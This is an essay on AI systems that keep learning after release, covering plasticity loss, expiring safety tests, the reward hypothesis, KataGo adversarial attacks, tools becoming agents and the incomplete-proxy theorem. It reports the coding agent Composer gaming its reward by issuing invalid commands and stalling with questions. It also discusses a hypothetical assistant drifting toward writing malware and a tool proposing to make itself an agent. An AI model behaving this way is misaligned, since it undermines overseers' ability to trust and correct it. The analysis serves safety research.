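The step 1/n shrinks with every reading, and after 1,000 readings it is about a thousandth. If those readings averaged 10 and the next 100 are all 20, the average rises to only (1,000 × 10 + 100 × 20)/1,100 = 10.91. It would take 9,000 readings of 20 to reach 19.

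The machine could instead move a constant tenth of the way to each reading:

m ← m + 0.1(x − m)

Every reading then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after k readings the estimate is 20 − 10 × 0.9ᵏ. It passes 19 at the 22nd reading, and after 100 readings it is 19.9997.

The drawback is that noise in the readings keeps this estimate from ever settling. If each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the error of the plain average in an unchanging world shrinks as s/√n, to about 0.03s after 1,000 readings. The error of the constant-step estimate levels off at about 0.23s, however long the machine runs. A smaller step would reduce the noise but slow the response, and the best compromise depends on how often the world changes, which the engineers may not know.

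The constant-step machine also can't distinguish a change in the world from a fault in the sensor. If the sensor jams at 20 while the true value is still 10, the machine's estimate will be badly wrong within a few dozen readings, whereas the plain average will stay nearly right for much longer.

### What changes when a system learns

In the sensor example, learning changes one number inside the machine. A modern AI system can also adapt without changing its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues describe a system by an internal state z, which can include its weights, its notes and the conversation so far. The system draws its answer to an input x from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), so a change in z can change the answer to the same question. They distinguish a frozen system from three levels of continual learning.

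| Level | What changes in use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change | A model that handles every query separately |
| 1. In context | The text in front of the model | Until the session ends | A long conversation with a chatbot |
| 2. Storage | Notes or files outside the model | Across sessions | A chatbot's memory of its user |
| 3. Parameters | The system's own parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions | Research systems that update their weights in use |

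This is a stricter sense of "frozen" than having fixed weights. A chatbot that keeps notes on its users may have fixed weights, but it is at level 2 in the table. Where a system stores what it learns matters when something goes wrong. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an engineer can delete a harmful document from a system's store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights.

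Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count it as continual learning when a developer trains and releases a new version, because they are interested in systems that adapt by themselves. A weather model that its makers retrain every winter is therefore not a continual learner on their account.

### The case for learning in use

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) makes the most direct argument for continual learning, which is that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after release. It allows exceptions such as a perfect checkers engine, which has nothing left to learn because researchers have solved checkers. The argument covers machines for which no fixed policy within reach is the best one, and which still receive a usable reward after release. Behdin and colleagues call this "measurable deployment".

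Change can come from four sources. A machine's own actions can alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The surroundings can also change by themselves, through wear, the seasons or the market. People can change their minds about what they want the machine to do. And the machine can meet situations that its training never covered, since the world is much more complicated than anything a finite network can represent. A narrow task doesn't protect a machine from any of these. An industrial robot arm may repeat one movement for years, but its joints still wear and its accuracy drifts.

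To test the argument, the researchers used a simulated rod on a hinge that an agent must raise and hold upright by applying torque. In one version, friction at the hinge grows over time, as if it were rusting. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran it without further learning. With a clean hinge, the frozen copies eventually did as well as the learner. With a rusting hinge, the copies got worse because the torques they had learned were too weak for the stiffer joint, while the learner stayed close to its best performance. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

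They also report commercial successes. Since 2021 the taxi company Lyft has used a system that learns from its own matches between drivers and passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes the choices available for the next one. The system brought Lyft over $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened waiting times. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, retrains on their reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. After this training it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

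All this is good evidence that learning in use can be useful, but the claim about safety has less support. Behdin and colleagues say that fixed policies are no safer, because they either "degrade unsafely" or need human intervention, which carries its own risks. The rusting hinge shows only that a fixed policy can degrade, and whether this is unsafe depends on the job. An outdated insulin pump controller could seriously hurt a patient whose body had changed, whereas an outdated film recommender would only make worse suggestions. The need for human intervention may also be an advantage, because an engineer who has to retrain a machine gets a chance to test it.

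The argument also depends on a reward that people can trust. Behdin and colleagues say so, and they note that a failing sensor would corrupt what the machine learns. But their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and revenue, which a company can measure accurately even though they may be poor proxies for what its customers want.

Cursor has met this problem with Composer, a coding agent that it also retrains on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training originally discarded any example in which Composer gave a software tool an invalid command. Composer learned to give invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not lower its reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written.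 This habit would have drastically reduced its editing, but the engineers caught it through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with, because people trying to get something done soon complain. This is plausible for code, since a programmer can usually see whether a program runs. The argument would be weaker if users couldn't judge the result, or if the machine could satisfy them without helping them.

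### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

A machine that keeps learning can also get worse at its job even when the reward is right. The best-known way is catastrophic forgetting, which *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes as losing proficiency on old tasks when learning new ones. A neural network stores what it learns in a shared set of weights, so adjusting them to fit new data can ruin what they did before. Researchers first observed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still happens in large language models. It could affect a narrow machine too. A self-driving car that learned only from summer roads for months might get worse at driving on snow.

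Researchers have three main ways to keep a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. They can make the network revisit old data, limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or add capacity for new skills.

Loss of plasticity, a less familiar problem, makes a network bad at acquiring new skills, though it may still have its old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They paired up 1,000 kinds of object, with 700 pictures of each, to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder, and each test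 covered only what the network had just studied, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn.

The networks were up to 88 per cent accurate on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs, and sometimes worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports a fall from 89 to 77 per cent on tasks where guessing would score 50. Accuracy declined in this way across many network designs and settings, and some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the decline worse.

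In another experiment, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time while still practising on the earlier ones. Up to 40 kinds, its earlier training gave it an advantage over a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. By the end, its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new network's.

The most relevant result for narrow machines comes from a simulated ant-like robot whose only job was to walk forwards quickly and efficiently. In one version of the experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept the friction of the floor constant for 50 million steps, so neither the job nor the world changed. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm improved the robot's walking for about 3 million steps, and then performance collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every attempt. The network's weights had kept growing, and most of its units had become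 dormant, meaning they had almost stopped responding to anything.

A machine can therefore keep learning without continuing to improve. The robot had a narrow task and a learning algorithm that never stopped, yet it ended up performing much worse than it had near the start. Anyone who fears that a narrow machine will become ever more powerful needs a further argument that it would keep improving. But treating loss of plasticity as a safety feature would be a mistake, because engineers can largely prevent it, and a machine that gets worse at controlling something dangerous is also a hazard.

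One way to do so is to penalise large weights. Another is continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues designed to replace the least useful units in the network as it learns. They track each unit's usefulness u with the rule

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights on its outgoing connections. The algorithm occasionally gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't immediately disturb what the network does. In the 100-object experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last layer for every 200 updates. Continual backpropagation maintained the ability to learn over thousands of picture tasks. With a slight penalty on large weights, it also kept improving the robot's walking throughout the 50 million steps.

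These networks were small compared with a modern language model, and a comparable study of language models would have cost too much. Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind continual backpropagation, nevertheless called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, on the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The 2024 experiments don't establish this, because they tested whether networks could learn new things, not whether they retained old ones. Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

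Nested Learning, a design from Google researchers, treats a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds, so that slow parts can preserve what fast parts would overwrite. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told IBM's magazine that the results don't solve forgetting but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it.

### Test results that expire

The main safety objection to continual learning is that test results become outdated as the weights change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Testers confirm before release that CodeBot refuses to write malware, but its weights then change as people use it. Some users object to refusals, saying they are security professionals, and most of them are. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less often, even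 though nobody has attacked it. After six months, the original test results no longer describe how it behaves.

Safety training is particularly vulnerable to this because it is stored in the same weights as everything else, so later learning can overwrite it. CodeBot is hypothetical, but researchers have since measured declines in safety among agents that train themselves. Testing more often helps only up to a point, because a machine that learns from every interaction also learns from the tests and may learn to pass them without becoming safe.

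A narrow learner is easier to keep certified than a general one. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that engineers can run a full set of tests after every learning step if a machine learns well-defined tasks. They think this is impossible for a general system that learns separately from each user, because there are too many tasks and too many diverging copies. The narrow learner keeps this advantage only if its tests are updated as the world changes. In the sensor example, a test that still expects the answer 10 would fail the machine that has correctly moved to 20 and pass the one that is stuck near 11.

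For general systems, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating trajectories, the paths along which a system's behaviour can change. Before release, testers would run many copies through long simulated histories, with ordinary users in some and attackers in others. At intervals they would pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do. This would give a rough map of the behaviour the system can reach. They would then use the recorded histories to train a monitor to predict a system's later behaviour from its current state and likely inputs. After release, the monitor could warn engineers before the system became dangerous.

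This proposal is sensible, but it could fail for two reasons. A learning system might be chaotic, like the weather, so that a tiny difference in experience leads to very different behaviour later. It might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulated histories might lead only to the harmless ones. No number of good histories can rule out either problem, though a single bad one is enough to reveal it.

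Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend designing systems that avoid these obstacles, for example with learning rules that pull different copies back together. The constant-step sensor estimate has this property. If one copy starts at 10 and another at 30 and both receive the same readings, each reading shrinks the gap between them by a tenth, and after 100 readings it is about 0.0005. Nobody has shown that a large network can learn well while in use and still be this predictable. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that passed its tests, and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds the limit.

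Defenders of continual learning can reply that frozen systems go out of date too. A version of CodeBot trained in January would know nothing about a code library released in March. Conditions can also change from those the engineers tested, so even a frozen system's certificate can stop being valid.

This reply is correct, but a continual learner is harder to manage than a frozen machine. With a frozen machine, engineers mainly have to watch the world, and they can repeat an old test to investigate a failure. With a continual learner, the machine and the world both change, and each can affect the other. Engineers can also keep a frozen machine reasonably up to date by releasing tested new versions, as Drexler proposes for his services. This sacrifices some performance between versions, which seems acceptable for most jobs because engineers know which machine is in use. The loss may be too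 great for a robot on another planet, for example, which could meet conditions that nobody had foreseen.

### How far deployed models learn in late 2026

Most deployed language models still have fixed weights. When a model seems to learn about a user, the system is usually consulting stored notes. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once released, and proposed a separate "sleep" phase in which a model would absorb new facts with less forgetting. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that somebody would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" that year. Transformer points out that fixed weights have a benefit, since malicious users could easily corrupt a chatbot that learned from everyone's feedback.

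Composer is one of the clearest commercial exceptions. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all of Composer's weights. It then tests whether the new version has got worse, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In a trial against the existing version, Jackson and colleagues found that 2.28 per cent more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and that dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

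Each Composer release is a gated update, a change that takes effect only after it passes a check fixed in advance. Composer is therefore better described as a rapid series of frozen models than as one model that never stops learning. The tests limit what each update can do, but they didn't prevent the broken commands or the evasive questions. Regulators already allow some medical devices to change through a similar process.

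The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited some of its own 27 billion weights, using graded answers to practice mathematics problems. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, and the three smaller models in the study either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced in this way.

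## Whether a narrow learner stays narrow

A machine built for one job could become general in two ways. It could pick up new abilities by itself because they help it do the job better, or its owners could give it more data, more tools or a more capable model. So far there is much more evidence for the second, though people who worry about narrow machines that never stop learning usually have the first in mind.

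### One reward in a rich world

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the best-known argument that a narrow goal can produce broad abilities, in *Reward is enough* (2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes Silver and colleagues' example of a machine that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To keep raising its score, the machine might have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move stones. Later, with the same goal, it might have to persuade people to help, invent new technology or set up a pebble-collecting company.

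This claim is about what the task requires, and it doesn't guarantee that a machine will meet the requirement. In AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*, Sutton said that reward is enough "for the problem" but not for the solution. A reward specifies what the machine has to achieve, but engineers still have to find a learning method that can achieve it.

The argument applies to a real machine only if several assumptions hold. The machine's world must be rich enough that broad abilities earn more reward than narrow ones. The machine must be able to perceive the relevant parts of that world and act on them. A pebble collector that can't communicate, for example, can't persuade anyone to help. Its learning method must be good enough to discover the abilities, and its network large enough to hold them. Finally, a single number must adequately represent the goal. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*,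 a set of lecture slides on the paper, describes the natural world as rich enough, but not most of the environments that researchers use for reinforcement learning. The slides also list maximising reward efficiently as an open challenge.

Vamplew and colleagues reject the last assumption. Animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain, and a weighted sum of several objectives can miss good compromises between them. Suppose a machine can choose among three plans that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for safety and speed. If safety has weight w and speed has weight 1 − w, the third plan scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise, even if everybody prefers it. Another formula could select it, such as taking the lower of the two scores, so the example is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single numbers.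 But Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent some preferences, such as always putting safety first and using speed only to break ties.

They accept that one reward could lead a machine to acquire knowledge and imitate others. They doubt that it would prepare the machine for new tasks, because a machine that has only learned from one reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes.

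Other researchers have studied which goals a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that a standard kind of reward, which depends only on the current situation, cannot express every task. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treats this as a separate question from whether pursuing reward produces intelligence. The question about intelligence matters more for narrow machines, because their owners have already accepted a number as the goal.

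Steven Byrnes, in the blog post *Reward is not enough*, argues that one signal can't train every part of a mind. His example is a bird that has to learn a song and decide how long to practise. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that manages its time should get more reward for practising when the song sounds worse, because the bird then needs more practice. Evolution gave the two parts different signals. A learner with enough time might work out from a single reward that practice pays off later, so the example may show only that one signal is a slow way to learn, though that still matters for predicting what real machines will do.

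Glukhov (2022), in another paper titled *Reward is not enough*, objects to another of the original examples. Silver et al. imagined a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. They thought it would need perception, memory, language and enough social skill to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents to keep the kitchen clean. People would have to supply constraints from outside and revise them whenever the family got a parakeet or had a baby. This is a good reason not to build such a robot, but it is not a reason to expect the robot to stay narrow, because a machine that could defeat a whole family would already have fairly broad abilities.

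TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". The criticism is harsh but partly fair, since the hypothesis includes no measure of how rich an environment has to be. If a machine trains for years and stays narrow, a defender can always say its environment wasn't rich enough.

### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something more exact. They consider an agent that follows instructions such as "reach this state, and then that one", and show that an agent which is good at enough of them must have learned how its environment works. It must contain a world model, which here means an approximation of the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. (The term is ambiguous, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist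 Agents* (2026) notes that people also use it for video generators and learned simulators.)

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or choices. Suppose a robot drops a cup 30 per cent of the time when picking it up, and we ask it to try 100 times. It must first move left if it is aiming for at most k drops, or right if it is aiming for more than k. A competent robot chooses whichever outcome is more likely. It will go right when k is 29 and left when k is 30, so we can infer the 30 per cent drop rate from where it switches, without looking inside the robot. By asking enough questions like this, someone could reconstruct the whole environment from the agent's answers.

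Let n be the largest number of steps in the instructions, and suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.24 when n is 11, but no larger than 0.024 when n is 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans therefore needs a more accurate model.

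The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent must see the whole state, must not choose its actions at random, and must be competent at a wide range of instructions. The fixed probabilities are awkward here because people mostly want endless learning for worlds that change. The competence requirement seems less strict in practice. In experiments on random worlds with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some instructions, but the average error of the recovered models still shrank roughly as 1/√n.

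Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds if the agent sees only part of the state and if it acts at random, as long as δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that instructions offering only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act at random. He warns that the result for partly hidden worlds might fail if the agent were penalised for taking longer.

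None of this shows that a narrow learner will become general. The theorem describes what an agent must know if it can already do many things. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no world model to be perfect at goals it must reach in the next step, so a machine optimising only for the next click might not need one. And a world model in this sense covers only the agent's own environment. A program that could reach any position on a Go board on request would contain a model of Go, but it wouldn't need to know anything about electricity or the people who own it.

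Although the theorem mentions all instructions of up to n steps, the proof uses only n fairly simple ones. Learning a small set of tasks could therefore force a machine to acquire a model that is useful for many others. A warehouse robot that had learned to fetch any item might have a detailed enough model of the building to block every exit. It would have no reason to do so while its goal was fetching things, but if somebody gave it that new goal, it would need little further training.

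### Go programs that have trained for years

Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves are the best available test of whether long training on one task leads to other abilities. KataGo is a free Go program that trains on computers lent by volunteers, and Leela Chess Zero is a similar project for chess. KataGo's current training run has produced more than 106 million training games and 958 networks since November 2020, and it added about 408,000 games in a recent week. Each network is fixed once published, but training has continued on the same task for six years.

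KataGo's run that ended in June 2020 finished more than 700 Elo points above its run from a year earlier. In the Elo rating system, a player with a 700-point lead should score about 98 per cent of the available points. The current run started from where that one ended, and its newest network is also its strongest. The project warns that its ratings may be slightly inflated, because the networks play only against one another.

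A good deal of this progress came from the developers, who have repeatedly moved the run to larger or better-designed networks. In August 2026 they introduced transformers, the design behind most language models, and they describe these new networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones.

More training did not take KataGo beyond Go either. Its developers list skills such as playing on boards of many sizes, under many rules and with handicaps, and predicting score and territory. More training can even make the program narrower. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a version that spent a few months training only on the small 9×9 board. It is probably one of the strongest networks for that size, but its developers warn that it "will have forgotten" how to judge positions on other boards.

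Long training did not make these programs reliable at Go, either. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to predict. This worked even when KataGo's search made ten million visits to possible positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

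Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix the weakness. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, adding examples of the trap to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even with KataGo making 65,536 search visits per move. Another attacker used a completely different trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones.

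For the second defence, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender rarely lost to the earlier attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits per move. For the third defence, they built a Go program from a transformer, which also lost to the ring trap.

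Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An opponent that is an exact copy shares the program's blind spots, so neither side ever exploits them. Human players can easily learn to avoid the trap. KataGo's 2026 networks came after these experiments and may do better, but changing the design was not enough to fix the problem in 2024. It seems a machine can practise one task for years, far surpass every human at it, and still not learn something about the task that an amateur could explain.

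### What kept the engines narrow

KataGo's network receives a board position and the rules in force, and outputs estimates about moves, score and territory. In a game, it can only place a stone or pass. It trains in a simulated world where only the stones affect who wins. Knowledge of chemistry or human psychology would not help it win, and it has no way to acquire or use such knowledge.

The engines therefore don't refute *Reward is enough*, because their world is much too simple to meet its conditions. They do show that endless learning doesn't by itself make a narrow learner broader. The features that kept them narrow also made them easy to train. As a contributor to the discussion of *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* points out, reinforcement learning worked so well in games partly because engineers could build games whose rewards a program can't cheat. A simulated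 game is also easy to repeat millions of times. Most real-world jobs have neither advantage, so it would be hard to train an engine like KataGo on them for six years.

A news feed is a harder case. It too has few moves, since it can only choose which post to show next. But the environment that supplies its reward includes people, and anything it learns about their moods, friendships and political opinions could earn it more clicks. With a large network and rich enough data, it could learn to predict people very well even if nobody asked it to. It still couldn't quarry pebbles or start a company, however much it learned, because it has no way to practise these things. I expect such a machine to get better at influencing its users through the one channel it has, but not to become general.

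### Advisers and agents

Owners can broaden what a machine does much faster than it can by itself, most simply by letting it act on its own advice. In an essay that Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents. A tool shows a person the best-scoring action, as a map application does with routes, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to consist of tools by default, and thought they would be far safer than agents.

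Gwern argues that agents will displace tools, firstly because the person becomes a bottleneck. If a machine does a share p of the work and becomes s times faster at it, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, improving the machine can at most double the system's speed. A competitor who removes the supervisor has no such limit. Supervisors can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people played with computer help, the humans originally chose most of the moves. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided who won. Customers also tend to want the result rather than advice, just as people ask for directions in order to get somewhere.

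Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to study and which experiments to run, and it can do anything a tool can by choosing not to act. Gwern admits that this last point assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. A bigger problem is that Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of an image to examine as an "action". Such choices improve results, but a scanner that looks more closely at a shadow is no more able to affect the outside world. A company could get most of this benefit without giving the machine that ability.

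The opposing view is that tools and agents will specialise, and tools will supply most of the intelligence. Developers spent roughly 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5 on training a model to predict text from a fixed collection, and only the remainder on turning that model into a chatbot. That chatbot is old, and the proportion may have changed. But more than five years after Byrnes wrote *Reward is not enough*, a reader who returned to it still described current systems as a huge predictive core with comparatively little reinforcement learning on top.

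Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Tools want to become agents* that a very capable tool, asked for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, might propose turning itself into an agent with that goal. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so this might be the best plan for almost any goal. The conversion need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has the same effect.

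Commenters objected that a map application asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't give the route to Timbuktu, and that there is no reason a tool told to do something finite and stop would create an agent that carries on. Armstrong answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains. He is right about that, but to propose creating such an agent, the tool would have to search through plans that include changes to itself, which would require a good deal of information about software, people and its own abilities. KataGo can only propose moves, so it could never propose such a plan. Armstrong's argument is about general tools, and he conceded that it was an open question how far his simple example applies to the real world.

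By 2026, Gwern's economic prediction looks largely correct. Companies sell agents that use software and change files, and Cursor's Composer retrains on its users' reactions. Where a person still makes the final decision, it is often because the law requires it or a mistake could be serious, and Gwern allowed for both. The opposing view has also held up, because these agents mostly get their breadth from models that learned by predicting text. The two views are compatible, and together they are rather worrying. If the predictor holds most of the ability, an owner can turn it into an agent with comparatively little work, without training a model from scratch.

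Armstrong's route, however, has hardly been needed. Developers openly turned their models into agents because customers wanted them to. One commenter on his post had asked how to stop people from making a tool more agent-like when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This is closer to what happened than a tool with a hidden plan. An owner might let a program read email, then draft replies, then send the routine ones. Each step saves time and looks harmless, and none requires the program to learn anything.

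New permissions make less difference to what a machine can do if its competence is narrow. KataGo could do nothing with access to a bank account, because it can only produce Go moves. To make use of the account, its owner would have to replace the network with a general model, like the one inside Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO. The product could keep the same name, interface and official job, so users might not notice that it no longer ran on a narrow system.

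## What happens when one measure is optimised without end

Even a narrow machine can do a great deal of damage if the measure it optimises leaves out something people care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that under certain conditions this damage will eventually occur, whatever method the machine uses.

### The incomplete-proxy theorem

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring an attribute that people value. U(s) is the true value of the state to people, and a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C represents a shared limit on resources. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute. More of an attribute is therefore always better, but once the world reaches the resource limit, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute i also has a floor bᵢ, below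 which it cannot fall.

People give a robot a proxy Ũ that counts only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The robot changes the world gradually, moving only through possible states, and pushes the proxy towards the highest value the limit allows. These are the only assumptions about the robot. It needs no self-awareness or broad knowledge, so the results apply to a narrow machine as long as it can shift resources between attributes.

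Theorem 1 describes where the robot ends up. If the state settles at some point s*, then

s*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the proxy leaves out.

As long as an uncounted attribute is above its floor, the robot can raise its score by taking a little from it and using the freed resources on a counted attribute, so the state has not settled.

Life at the floor may be tolerable, so Theorem 1 doesn't show that anybody is worse off. Theorem 2 deals with this. Call the optimisation "u-costly" if pushing the proxy to its limit brings the true value down to u or lower. The theorem says that two conditions are equivalent:

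1. For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every number u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that counts fewer than L attributes, and every uncounted attribute k, there is a number B such that the optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

"Compact" here roughly means that a big enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

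The first condition implies the second. The set of possible states worth at least u is compact, so one of its members has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, the robot can take a small amount ε from attribute k and add a small amount δ to a counted attribute, provided that the floor of k is low enough. The new state scores higher than anything in the set. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum must therefore eventually leave the set and stay outside it, where the true value is below u. Conversely, if the set is not compact, some attribute can grow without limit while the value stays at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then construct a proxy that rewards this harmless growth.

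Since u can be any number, the possible loss is unlimited if the floors are low enough. The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Apart from some technical requirements, it is enough that the value added by each further unit of an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, falls towards zero.

The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best arrangement gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss is limited because squaring makes a negative attribute use up resources too, so the system gains nothing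 by pushing diversity below zero. Squaring also breaks the assumption that C rises with every attribute. The size of the loss depends heavily on how far the neglected attributes can fall.

### A clinic with ten hours

Suppose a clinic divides 10 hours of staff time each day between *a* hours of work that managers measure, such as appointments, and *b* hours of work that they don't, such as following up worrying test results. The true value of the day is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra hour of either kind adds less than the one before, and neglecting either kind completely is disastrous. A scheduling program's score depends only on *a*.

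| Measured work, a | Unmeasured work, b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the clinic starts with two hours of measured work, the program adds value at first. Past five hours of measured work it reduces value, but its score still rises in every row of the table, so managers who look only at the score can't tell when the improvement ended. The last step adds about five minutes of measured work and destroys more than twice as much value as the move from five hours to nine.

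The example fits the theorem exactly if the attributes are x = ln a and y = ln b. The true value is then x + y, the limit is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 10, and lowering the floor on y always permits a lower value. However, the loss is unlimited partly because of the logarithm. To bring the value down to −100, the program would have to cut b to about 10⁻⁴⁴ hours, which is meaningless in a real clinic. In practice b would reach zero, and the harm would be whatever happens to patients when nobody follows up their results. That harm could be terrible but would be finite, and it would be much smaller if the unmeasured work were tidying the waiting room.

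If the clinic reserves one hour of unmeasured work (b) that the program can't reassign, the program moves the other nine hours to measured work, and the value stops falling at 2.20. The program still moves every hour it can, as Theorem 1 predicts, but the worst result is now tolerable.

### When the result fails

A floor such as the protected hour is the simplest way to prevent the outcome described in the theorem. It works only for attributes that somebody thought to protect, and it has to be set at an acceptable level, because the program will reduce the attribute to that level.

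Limiting the machine's reach also works. The theorem assumes that the robot can keep shifting resources until the proxy is as high as possible. If the scheduling program could move no more than two hours from an even split, the worst it could do would be a split of seven hours and three, with a value of 3.04. This is good support for the case for narrow machines, but only if "narrow" refers to reach. Narrow competence gives no protection here, since the program in the clinic can already only fill in a timetable.

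The result also fails if the objective is complete. A program that maximised ln a + ln b would settle at five hours each, however long it ran. Complete objectives exist in games, where winning may be all that anyone wants from the program, but they are rare in clinics. Another exception is when counted and uncounted attributes help each other. If following up test results prevented so many emergencies that it freed time for appointments, a program that had learned this would do some of the unmeasured work to raise its score.

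Finally, the theorem is about a proxy that stays the same for ever, and people can change it.

### Revising the measure

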